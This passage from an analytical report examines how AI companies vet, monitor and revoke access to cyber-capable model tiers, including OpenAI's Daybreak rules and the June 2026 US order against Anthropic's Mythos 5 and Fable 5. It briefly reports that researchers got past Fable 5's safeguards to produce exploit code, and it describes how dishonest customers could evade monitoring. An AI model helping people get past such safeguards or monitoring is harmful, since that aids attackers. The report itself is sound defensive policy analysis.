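4. The customer investigates, and can choose to show OpenAI the content if it wants to appeal or help with an inquiry.

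In another version, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form. OpenAI can also impose "Safety Retention" on a customer if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, and its staff may then read content that the automated systems flag. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, which would warn a customer who is misusing the model.

The published requirement covers GPT-6 Cyber. Approval for Daybreak doesn't by itself change a customer's retention settings, so a Daybreak Red customer with zero retention could apparently use the older GPT-5.6-Cyber with only the request-by-request checks.

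Private Safety Processing seems well suited to detecting stolen credentials. An honest customer can ask its engineer about an unexpected request and find out within minutes whether someone else made it. Customers can also resolve many of the false flags in the base-rate example, because they know which tests their clients ordered. Anthropic planned to introduce a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026. It looks for signs of stolen credentials, among other things, and sends the flags directly to the customer.

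Both systems are weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse. A reseller, a front or a dishonest owner would receive the alert and could explain it away. OpenAI would still know the alert's type and severity, but an authorised exploit and an exploit for sale might produce the same alert. OpenAI could ask to see the content, but an honest firm might refuse because of a promise to its own client. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such privacy systems, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the challenges for systems of this kind.

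## What does revocation recover?

Once monitoring or a tip reveals a leak, the AI company or the account's owner has to decide how much access to revoke, from a single login to an entire model. Revoking more access stops more misuse but also affects more honest users.

| What they withdraw | What stops | How soon | What survives | How the user might return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | One login, or every login on the account | Up to 30 minutes at OpenAI | API keys, and malware on the owner's computer | By stealing the next session token |
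| API key | Requests that use that key | At once, if OpenAI finds the key in public | Other keys and sessions | With another key |
| Account, or only its exemption | Everything that depends on that account | No published time | The user's other accounts | With a new account or a spare one |
| Person | Their membership of the organisation and their personal keys | When an administrator removes them | Shared keys they copied | Through a colleague, a new employer or a front |
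| Organisation | Access for all its staff | No published time | Staff members' individual accounts | Through another vetted firm |
| Model | Everyone's use of it | Within hours in June 2026 | Older models and downloadable ones | When the company restores it |

### Why a new password may not be enough

A thief with a session token or an API key doesn't need the password, so changing it may not stop them. At OpenAI, a password reset ends all current sessions within 30 minutes, according to the company's advice on unrecognised activity. Turning on multi-factor login doesn't end them, so OpenAI tells users to reset the password first.

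Thirty minutes gives a thief's software plenty of time to act, since thieves have tested stolen keys within ten seconds. A thief might also use the session to create an API key, which would keep working after the session ended. OpenAI's general security guide lists deleting keys as a separate step, but its shorter page on unrecognised activity doesn't mention keys. An owner who followed only the shorter page could remove the thief from ChatGPT but leave the thief's key active.

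People who log in through Google or Microsoft have to change their password there. OpenAI's advice doesn't specify whether this also ends their ChatGPT sessions, so they should log out of all devices as well. If malware took the token, the owner needs to clean the computer before doing either, or the malware can copy the next token too.

Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to use a physical security key and a stricter login mode. The mode, described in OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, turns off passwords, emailed codes and account recovery by email, and shortens sessions. This closes several ways back into an account, but the mode isn't available for ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which many vetted organisations presumably use.

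### Keys that outlast their owners

Removing a dismissed employee from an organisation's account may not cancel every key the employee has seen. According to Anthropic's *Admin API*, a personal key stops working when its user leaves the organisation, but a workspace key, which belongs to a project area instead of a person, keeps working. A service-account key also keeps working until the organisation archives the service account, even if the key's creator has left.

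This is sensible, because a company's software shouldn't fail whenever an engineer resigns. But it means the employer must also replace any shared key the person could have copied. Some keys have no expiry date, so a forgotten one could work for years.

A thief who steals an administrator's key can also use it to invite new members. Deleting the key would not remove anyone the thief had already invited, and an unanswered invitation stays open for 21 days. The organisation therefore has to check its members and invitations as well as its keys.

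Using a separate key for each project makes revocation easier. OpenAI can show usage by key, so the owner may be able to tell which one leaked and delete only that one. If a firm uses one key for everything, deleting it would interrupt all the firm's software, which gives the firm a reason to delay.

AI companies may also be unable to recognise a dismissed tester who later joins another vetted firm, because they haven't checked most of each firm's staff themselves.

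### The August removals from Daybreak Blue

In August 2026 OpenAI removed the Daybreak Blue exemption from a group of individual users without closing their accounts. It said these accounts were affected by a technical issue in its verification process, which it had corrected, and called the issue "our error". It invited the users to reapply under its current requirements but didn't guarantee they would regain access. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the number of accounts.

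OpenAI's statement doesn't explain the error. If the process had approved people who didn't qualify, the removals corrected a mistake, and some of those people should have failed the second time. If it had lost the records of valid approvals, people who were wrongly removed were then wrongly refused. The first explanation fits the statement slightly better, because OpenAI describes the removals as part of the correction.

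Users' complaints add detail but don't settle this. More than a dozen posts in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, describe losing access around 19 August. One user had passed the check on 11 August, and another had used the exemption for over a month. Several said they received no warning. An unsigned notice in the thread, apparently from OpenAI's staff, refers to "a limited set of users" and an email with instructions for verifying again.

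Some users then failed the new check. One reported three rejections, after which the site would not allow a fourth attempt. Another wrote that OpenAI's support staff had blamed the technical issue and told them to reapply, but could not reset the result when the system found them ineligible. The same post appears in a second thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), so a combined tally of complaints would count it twice.

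The posts are reasonably good evidence that some previously approved people could not regain access. They can't show how common this was, because people who verified again without trouble had little reason to post. They also don't show that the refusals were wrong, because users know that OpenAI approved them before but not whether it should have.

Those users had little recourse. According to OpenAI's guide at the time, Daybreak verification allowed no retries or appeals, and support staff could not override or explain a result.

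### The June order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A much larger revocation began on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide the models to any other country or to a "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties, and the order applied until further notice.

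The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A company can withdraw access selectively only if it has recorded the relevant fact about each user. Checking the identity of the person who signed an organisation's application doesn't establish the nationality of everyone who works there.

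The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the shutdown removed very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Part of the administration's complaint was its belief that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

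The legal basis was also new. One ground was an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The firm points out that the Commerce Department's earlier opinions had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such use, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power.

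Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview. Cutting off the newest model therefore left some vetted users with an older one that could also find and exploit serious flaws.

Access returned in stages:

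| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The government waives the licence for Mythos 5 for listed organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide, while Mythos 5 remains limited to approved US organisations |
| Later | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, receives Mythos 5 |

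The June waiver covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to an unnamed source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It was practical because Anthropic could check an organisation against a list without knowing each employee's nationality. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, so an organisation could lose access without doing anything wrong.

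ENISA waited longest for access. Constantin describes the agency as cut off, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Anthropic didn't propose giving ENISA access until late May and that the two spent months negotiating the terms. ENISA probably lost an account it had been promised rather than one it was already using, and the export order explains only part of the delay.

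Fable 5 also came back more restrictive, so honest users did not fully regain what they had before. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### When the wrong people lose access

The June shutdown took a few hours, while restoring Fable 5 took more than 18 days. For the first two weeks, Anthropic's customers could use neither new model. After that, only approved US organisations regained Mythos 5. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Many of them worked for companies that wanted the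 models back, so the letter is better evidence of disruption than of the size of the risk.

The Next Web (2026) reported on 24 June that Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had asked a federal judge to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls six days later, so the judge may never have had to decide whether the order was lawful.

Some wrongful removals are unavoidable if a company acts before it is certain. Let *p* be the chance that an account is compromised, *H* the harm that cutting it off would prevent, and *C* the cost of cutting off an honest user. Revocation then does more good than harm on average if

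*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In the monitoring example, 31% of the flagged accounts were compromised. Revoking all of them is worthwhile if *H* is more than about 2.2 times *C*. For an account that can produce working exploits, *H* could easily be larger than that, so a company might reasonably cut off a group of users who are mostly honest.

Those honest users would still be harmed, and a small testing firm could miss a client's deadline or lose the contract. An appeal would reduce *C*, and the company could keep the account suspended while it reviewed the case. Appeals also carry a risk, because an impostor gets another chance and may learn from the explanation what to fix. This is a fair reason not to explain a refusal in detail, but a weaker reason to deny any review, since staff could reconsider the evidence without revealing it.

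If an impostor passes the check with someone else's passport, banning that identity may block the passport's real owner, who might apply honestly a year later and have no way to correct the record.

### How quickly a banned user can return

A ban matters only for as long as the user needs to replace what they lost. If misuse continues for *L* days before each ban, and a replacement takes *D* days, the user has access for this share of the time:

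*L* / (*L* + *D*)

| Time to replace the account | Ban after 30 days of misuse | Ban after 10 days of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 2 days | 94% | 83% |
| 90 days | 25% | 10% |
| 1 year | 8% | 3% |

The first row describes a reseller with spare accounts. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. Banning one account in a network of 5,380 would remove less than 0.02% of the network. Faster detection doesn't help much here unless the company can find most of the accounts at once.

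A vetted identity is harder to replace. Anthropic may answer an application within two days, but a small firm without accreditation must have been registered for at least a year to get Red Team Access. A front company that started again after a ban would therefore be in the bottom row. An operator who had registered several companies in advance might return within days, and replacing a recruited front may cost only another recruit's fee. A real penetration tester has just one name and career, so the threat of a ban probably deters real testers more than professional criminals.

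The cost of replacing a revoked account also matters. Suppose, using invented prices throughout, that a vetted account costs $5,000 to set up and lasts 30 days. The seller needs to earn about $167 a day to break even, which would be hard if they were selling discounted text but easy if one customer would pay $10,000 for an exploit. Making accounts expensive to replace could therefore drive out bulk resellers but leave the few sellers whose customers want something dangerous.

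### Lawsuits and seized domains

A court can authorize the seizure of infrastructure that an AI company doesn't control. After Microsoft sued ten unnamed members of Storm-2139, the ring that used stolen Azure keys, the court let the company seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group's service, but it published no figures on usage before and after. Seizing a domain breaks customers' connections, but if the operators still have their software, they can set it up at another address.

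The lawsuit helped Microsoft identify people in the group, but it is less clear how much control it restored. Within about two months, Microsoft had named four defendants and identified other members, including two in the United States whose names it withheld to protect possible criminal investigations. The lawsuit also put Microsoft's lawyers at some risk, because some members published the lawyers' personal details and photographs.

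All four named defendants appeared to live outside the United States, where a US civil judgment is often hard to enforce. The wider trade also continued, as the proxies that Sysdig found and the later marketplace show. There is no public sign that Storm-2139 ran either, so Microsoft may still have stopped the people it sued.

Legal action should work better against a vetted firm that sells its access, because the AI company knows the firm's legal name and has a signed contract. OpenAI's terms would also let it recover some of its costs. But a firm that sells to two or three trusted buyers has no public website to seize, and the AI company would first have to prove that the firm sold its access rather than having it stolen.

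### What can be recovered

| What was lost | Can anyone recover it? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Control over future use | Mostly | Finding every session, key and account, and how quickly the user can replace them |
| Knowledge of what someone asked | If logs exist | How long the AI company or the customer keeps prompts and answers |
| The culprit's identity | Sometimes | Whether the account leads to a real person, and whether a court or the police help |
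| Access wrongly taken from honest users | Often, but sometimes late | Whether anyone can review the decision |
| Outputs already copied | Never | Nobody can confirm that every copy is gone |

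## Which designs leak less, and what do they cost legitimate users?

Nobody can take back an exploit once it's copied, so an AI company gains most from preventing the leak. Most available controls protect against stolen credentials. They do much less to stop a vetted user from willingly sharing access, and almost nothing to stop anyone from passing on an output.

The table shows which failures each control makes harder and which it leaves unaddressed. These are judgements based on how the controls work, since no AI company seems to have published leak rates with and without them.

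| Control | What it hinders | What it leaves open | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security key | Remote theft of the login | Stolen sessions and API keys, willing sharers, insiders, outputs | Buying keys, and possibly losing the account along with them |
| Session bound to a device | Use of a copied session token on another machine | Malware on the owner's machine, willing sharers, insiders, outputs | A new login on every device |
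| Short-lived credential | Resale and later use of a stolen credential | Thieves who act within minutes, insiders, outputs | More complicated software |
| Allowed network addresses | Use of a key from outside the organisation | Anyone working through its network, insiders, outputs | Trouble for staff who travel |
| Access limited to one project | Exposure through the organisation's other software and staff | Anyone who has that project's key, outputs | Administrative work |
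| Periodic re-checks | Impostors, and buyers whose seller won't help again | Sellers and fronts who will, insiders, outputs | Repeated identity checks and wrongful refusals |
| Use only inside a secured facility | Most remote theft and sharing, and some copying | Insiders, and findings that have to leave | Travel, delay and unfamiliar tools |

A physical security key stores a secret that can't leave the device. The key's response to a login challenge works only for the real website's address, so a fake login page gets nothing it can reuse. The key shows that someone has the right object, but not who that person is. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes this login step from the identity check that first links a person to the account.

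Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, argues that they disrupt the criminal trade in compromised accounts. That is plausible for stolen accounts, but an owner who sells access has the key and can log in for the buyer.

The key also gives little protection after login, when a thief can copy the session token. A server could make a copied token soon fail on another machine by tying the session to a secret in the computer's security chip. OpenAI shortens sessions in its stricter login mode, but doesn't mention binding them to a device in its description of the mode.

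Short-lived credentials rarely stop the first thief, who can use them within seconds, but they reduce the resale value of stolen credentials. A token that lasts an hour will have expired by the time a buyer finds it in a bundle of stolen data a week later.

Limiting access to one project reduces the number of people and keys that can leak the exemption. If a firm enables Daybreak for only ten of its 200 engineers, and everyone is equally likely to leak, the expected wait for the first leak becomes twenty times longer. The real gain is probably smaller, because thieves would target those ten.

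If a request to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra omits the Daybreak setting, the ordinary safeguards apply, whereas earlier models defaulted to the highest tier available. The new default protects against accidental use of a higher tier, but a thief with the project's key could still add the setting.

Periodic re-checks can also remove honest people. If each check wrongly refused 2% of them and a company ran four checks a year, about 8% would lose access over the year unless they could try again. OpenAI, which allowed no retries in August, now lets users try again if the system offers another attempt.

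The strictest design keeps the model inside a supervised facility. In one version, the operator's staff run the attack tests and customers receive only the findings. Customers then have no credential to lose or lend, but the findings still leave the facility, and the operator's staff could steal from inside, as Peter Williams did when he took exploits from a secure company network. Customers would also have to trust the operator with their confidential code. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to require this arrangement for its cyber tiers.

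### OpenAI's login rules from June to October

OpenAI tightened its rules for individual users twice in 2026. On 30 April, its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that individuals using its most permissive cyber models would have to turn on its stricter login mode from 1 June. At that point, a passkey stored in software met the requirement.

On 10 August, OpenAI announced that all individual Daybreak accounts would need a physical security key from 1 September. Yubico confirmed on 1 September that the requirement had taken effect, but wrongly described the login mode itself as new.

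But OpenAI's current overview gives existing individual users until 1 October to comply. Most likely, the rule applied to new applicants from 1 September and existing users got another month. OpenAI probably decided on the extension late, because its help page of 20 August still gave existing users a deadline of 1 September. It doesn't appear to have explained the change.

A passkey on a phone or in a password manager no longer meets the requirement. OpenAI accepts only certified keys whose secret can't be copied to another device, and it checks each key's model using signed information from the key. But users may still keep a software passkey as their second way to log in, which could weaken the rule. The setup has a separate step for choosing a "Daybreak key", so OpenAI may ask for the physical key before it allows exempted requests. OpenAI doesn't explain in its help pages when that happens.

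In April, OpenAI let organisations skip its login mode if they attested that their single sign-on resisted phishing. Single sign-on lets employees reach many services through one login their employer controls. OpenAI therefore relied on the customer's word about how secure that login was.

OpenAI's current guide, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, requires organisations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red, but not if they have only Blue. It doesn't mention the attestation or require physical keys. An application form or contract may still require the attestation. If none does, the current rule would be weaker than the earlier one in one respect, because an employer can enforce single sign-on and still let staff log in with a password and a texted code, both of which a fake login page can capture.

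Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* has a misleading title, because the physical-key rule covers individuals, who normally have only the weaker Blue exemption. Access to GPT-6 Cyber depends on the employer's login system and, for API requests, a list of allowed network addresses.

### What honest users pay

The keys are fairly cheap for a professional in a rich country. Yubico sells OpenAI users a pair for $68, less than half the retail price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key*. Yubico extended the offer to ten more countries in September, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico. Users can also buy other brands that meet the requirements. But Forrester points out that keys may be unavailable in some places and may be hard to use for people with limited dexterity or vision.

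Losing the keys can be much more disruptive. A user who loses every way to log in needs a recovery key saved during setup, and then has to wait 48 hours. The wait slows a thief trying to take over the account, but two days is a long time for someone responding to an attack. Without a recovery key, the user may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't restore it. That restriction also stops a thief from talking support staff into handing over the account.

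Independent researchers also get less access because only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. A junior tester at an approved firm may therefore have a stronger exemption than an experienced freelancer. Independent researchers also need a paid ChatGPT plan.

Small firms can apply as organisations, but OpenAI may require a check of the business, and a firm with three staff may lack single sign-on or a fixed network address. Some individual Blue users could be required to use the stricter login mode but be unable to enrol in it. Membership of a ChatGPT Business workspace doesn't exempt them, yet the mode isn't available to accounts on an email domain that an organisation has claimed. OpenAI advises users who can't enrol to contact support.

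Some defenders can't qualify because OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. A hospital in an excluded country may face attackers who use downloadable models, or stolen access to the models the hospital can't get. The hospital can also download a model, but it needs staff and computers to run one.

Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. Besides a government ID, OpenAI considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update. This is a particular problem for security researchers who work under a pseudonym, sometimes because they investigate criminals or governments. Thieves could also use a leaked list of approved users to choose which accounts to target. Requiring a physical key would reduce privacy little, since users can prove they have the key without revealing their name. More frequent identity checks would reduce it further, especially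 if each one required a new selfie.

### Matching the restriction to the risk

A framework called differential access offers a way to decide which models justify these costs. It aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers, and has three approaches that become stricter as a model's capabilities become more dangerous:

| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk | Potentially everyone, with active help for important defenders |
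| Manage Access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk | Defenders who pass checks, at different levels |
| Deny by Default | Highest-risk, such as skills that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A few selected defenders, under close monitoring |

The developer first measures the model's cyber skill on AISI's scale, which runs from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state). The highest score counts, so the developer should treat a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another as a 5.

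It then considers how securely each defender could use the model and how many other people depend on that defender. A major operating-system developer might get a model with minimal safeguards. A smaller security firm might get help writing a demonstration exploit, but not a plan for attacking a named target. The operating-system developer is better protected but also a more attractive target for foreign spies.

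A model's skill level is only a rough measure of its risk, because the risk also depends on which other models are available. A level 5 model is much more dangerous when no one else has one than when anyone can download its equal. The framework partly allows for this by favouring wider access once open models have caught up. A tier's restrictions should therefore have something like an expiry date, which the developer can bring forward or postpone depending on how quickly open models improve.

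OpenAI's tiers roughly follow the framework, since Red requires more than Blue and GPT-6 Cyber requires its own approval. The physical-key rule is an exception because it is strictest for individuals with the weaker exemption.

Strict tiers can also widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, according to the framework. Water utilities, schools and clinics are frequent targets, but they often lack the staff to use a restricted model securely. One remedy is to give access to companies that protect many such organisations. OpenAI, for example, lets approved partners build its cyber models into their products and services.

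Another option is for the provider to pay for access directly. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free API credits, plus Daybreak access and technical help, according to its *Daybreak for frontline defenders*. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical-infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidies but doesn't guarantee them. Both schemes help more defenders but also create more places where access can leak.

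### The case for a tier that leaks

A tier can be useful even if some outsiders get in, because most attackers still have to wait and defenders can repair software in the meantime. Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before models similar to Mythos Preview became available to attackers. The AI company may also have a record of requests from the attackers who do get in, which can expose them, and it can cut them off. Someone who downloads a model leaves no such record with its developer.

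OpenAI concedes that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse, but argues that giving defenders wide access is crucial to speeding up and automating their work.

How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it, since a vulnerability that has been found but not repaired is still open to attack. The argument about exposure is weaker because it works best against careless attackers and depends on records the AI company may not have.

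### Releasing only what could tolerably leak

A more cautious view is that a company should give a tier only what it could tolerate leaking, because once thousands of people have access, some leak is very likely and nobody can recover the outputs. An approval process may make a company feel safe enough to release something it would never have released if it had expected a leak.

A simple calculation shows when this rule makes sense. Let *q* be the chance of a serious leak before the capability becomes freely available, *H* the harm from that leak, and *B* the benefit to defenders from having access early. Leaving other costs aside, opening the tier does more good than harm on average if

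*B* > *q* × *H*

If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking per year (an invented rate), a tier with 4,000 holders will almost certainly leak within five months, so the benefit of access has to exceed the full harm of a leak. With 25 holders, the chance is about 10%, and a benefit one-tenth as large as the harm would be enough. The cautious rule therefore suits large tiers but is too strict for very small ones, unless the harm would be so great that even a 10% chance is unacceptable. Dangerous biology is the clearest candidate for that exception, because no software patch can undo the harm.

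The calculation also assumes that every leak does serious harm, but the Discord group's websites did not. A company would need to estimate how far access might spread and what outsiders would do with it, and there is little public evidence on either.

OpenAI's decisions in August were consistent with the cautious rule. It released GPT-5.6-Cyber to the Red tier after judging that the model's hacking ability fell below its "Critical" threshold. Days earlier, it had delayed its Astra model because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But OpenAI didn't present the delay as a judgement about what a tier might leak, and the delay was temporary. It gave OpenAI time to prepare, and OpenAI now offers Astra to the public with standard safeguards and to Red organisations with reduced refusals.

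### The security leaders' letter

Others argue that narrow access harms defenders more than attackers. The best-known statement of this view is a June 2026 open letter from security executives opposing the US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group, which also asked the government to assess AI risks openly and scientifically.

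Poireault (2026) counted 54 signatories in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. The list had grown to 126 by the time SC Media published *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, including at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives.

The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7 could do similar work. They added that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that China's government probably had better models in private.

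Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers, which is the strongest part of the case. A ransomware gang will ignore a ban that a hospital's security team obeys. Ordinary safeguards create a similar imbalance. Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates. An attacker can look for a model that refuses less.

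The claim that the models were not unique is harder to use because it supports both sides. If other models could do the same work, neither attackers nor defenders lost much when Fable disappeared. The signatories could reply that changing models in the middle of a job is disruptive and that even a small advantage matters across millions of lines of code, but neither point shows that the loss was large.

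Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities that they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter contradicted itself. He also noted that most defenders still couldn't use Mythos if the government lifted the order, because Anthropic had limited the model to Glasswing members.

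Given Korman's point, the letter's signatories could consistently support strict verified-access tiers for Mythos, because they were mainly defending a public model with safeguards. Their argument is strongest against a tier that excludes capable defenders after attackers have found an equivalent model elsewhere. Later tests support their estimate of the gap, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests about five months after Mythos 5 was released.
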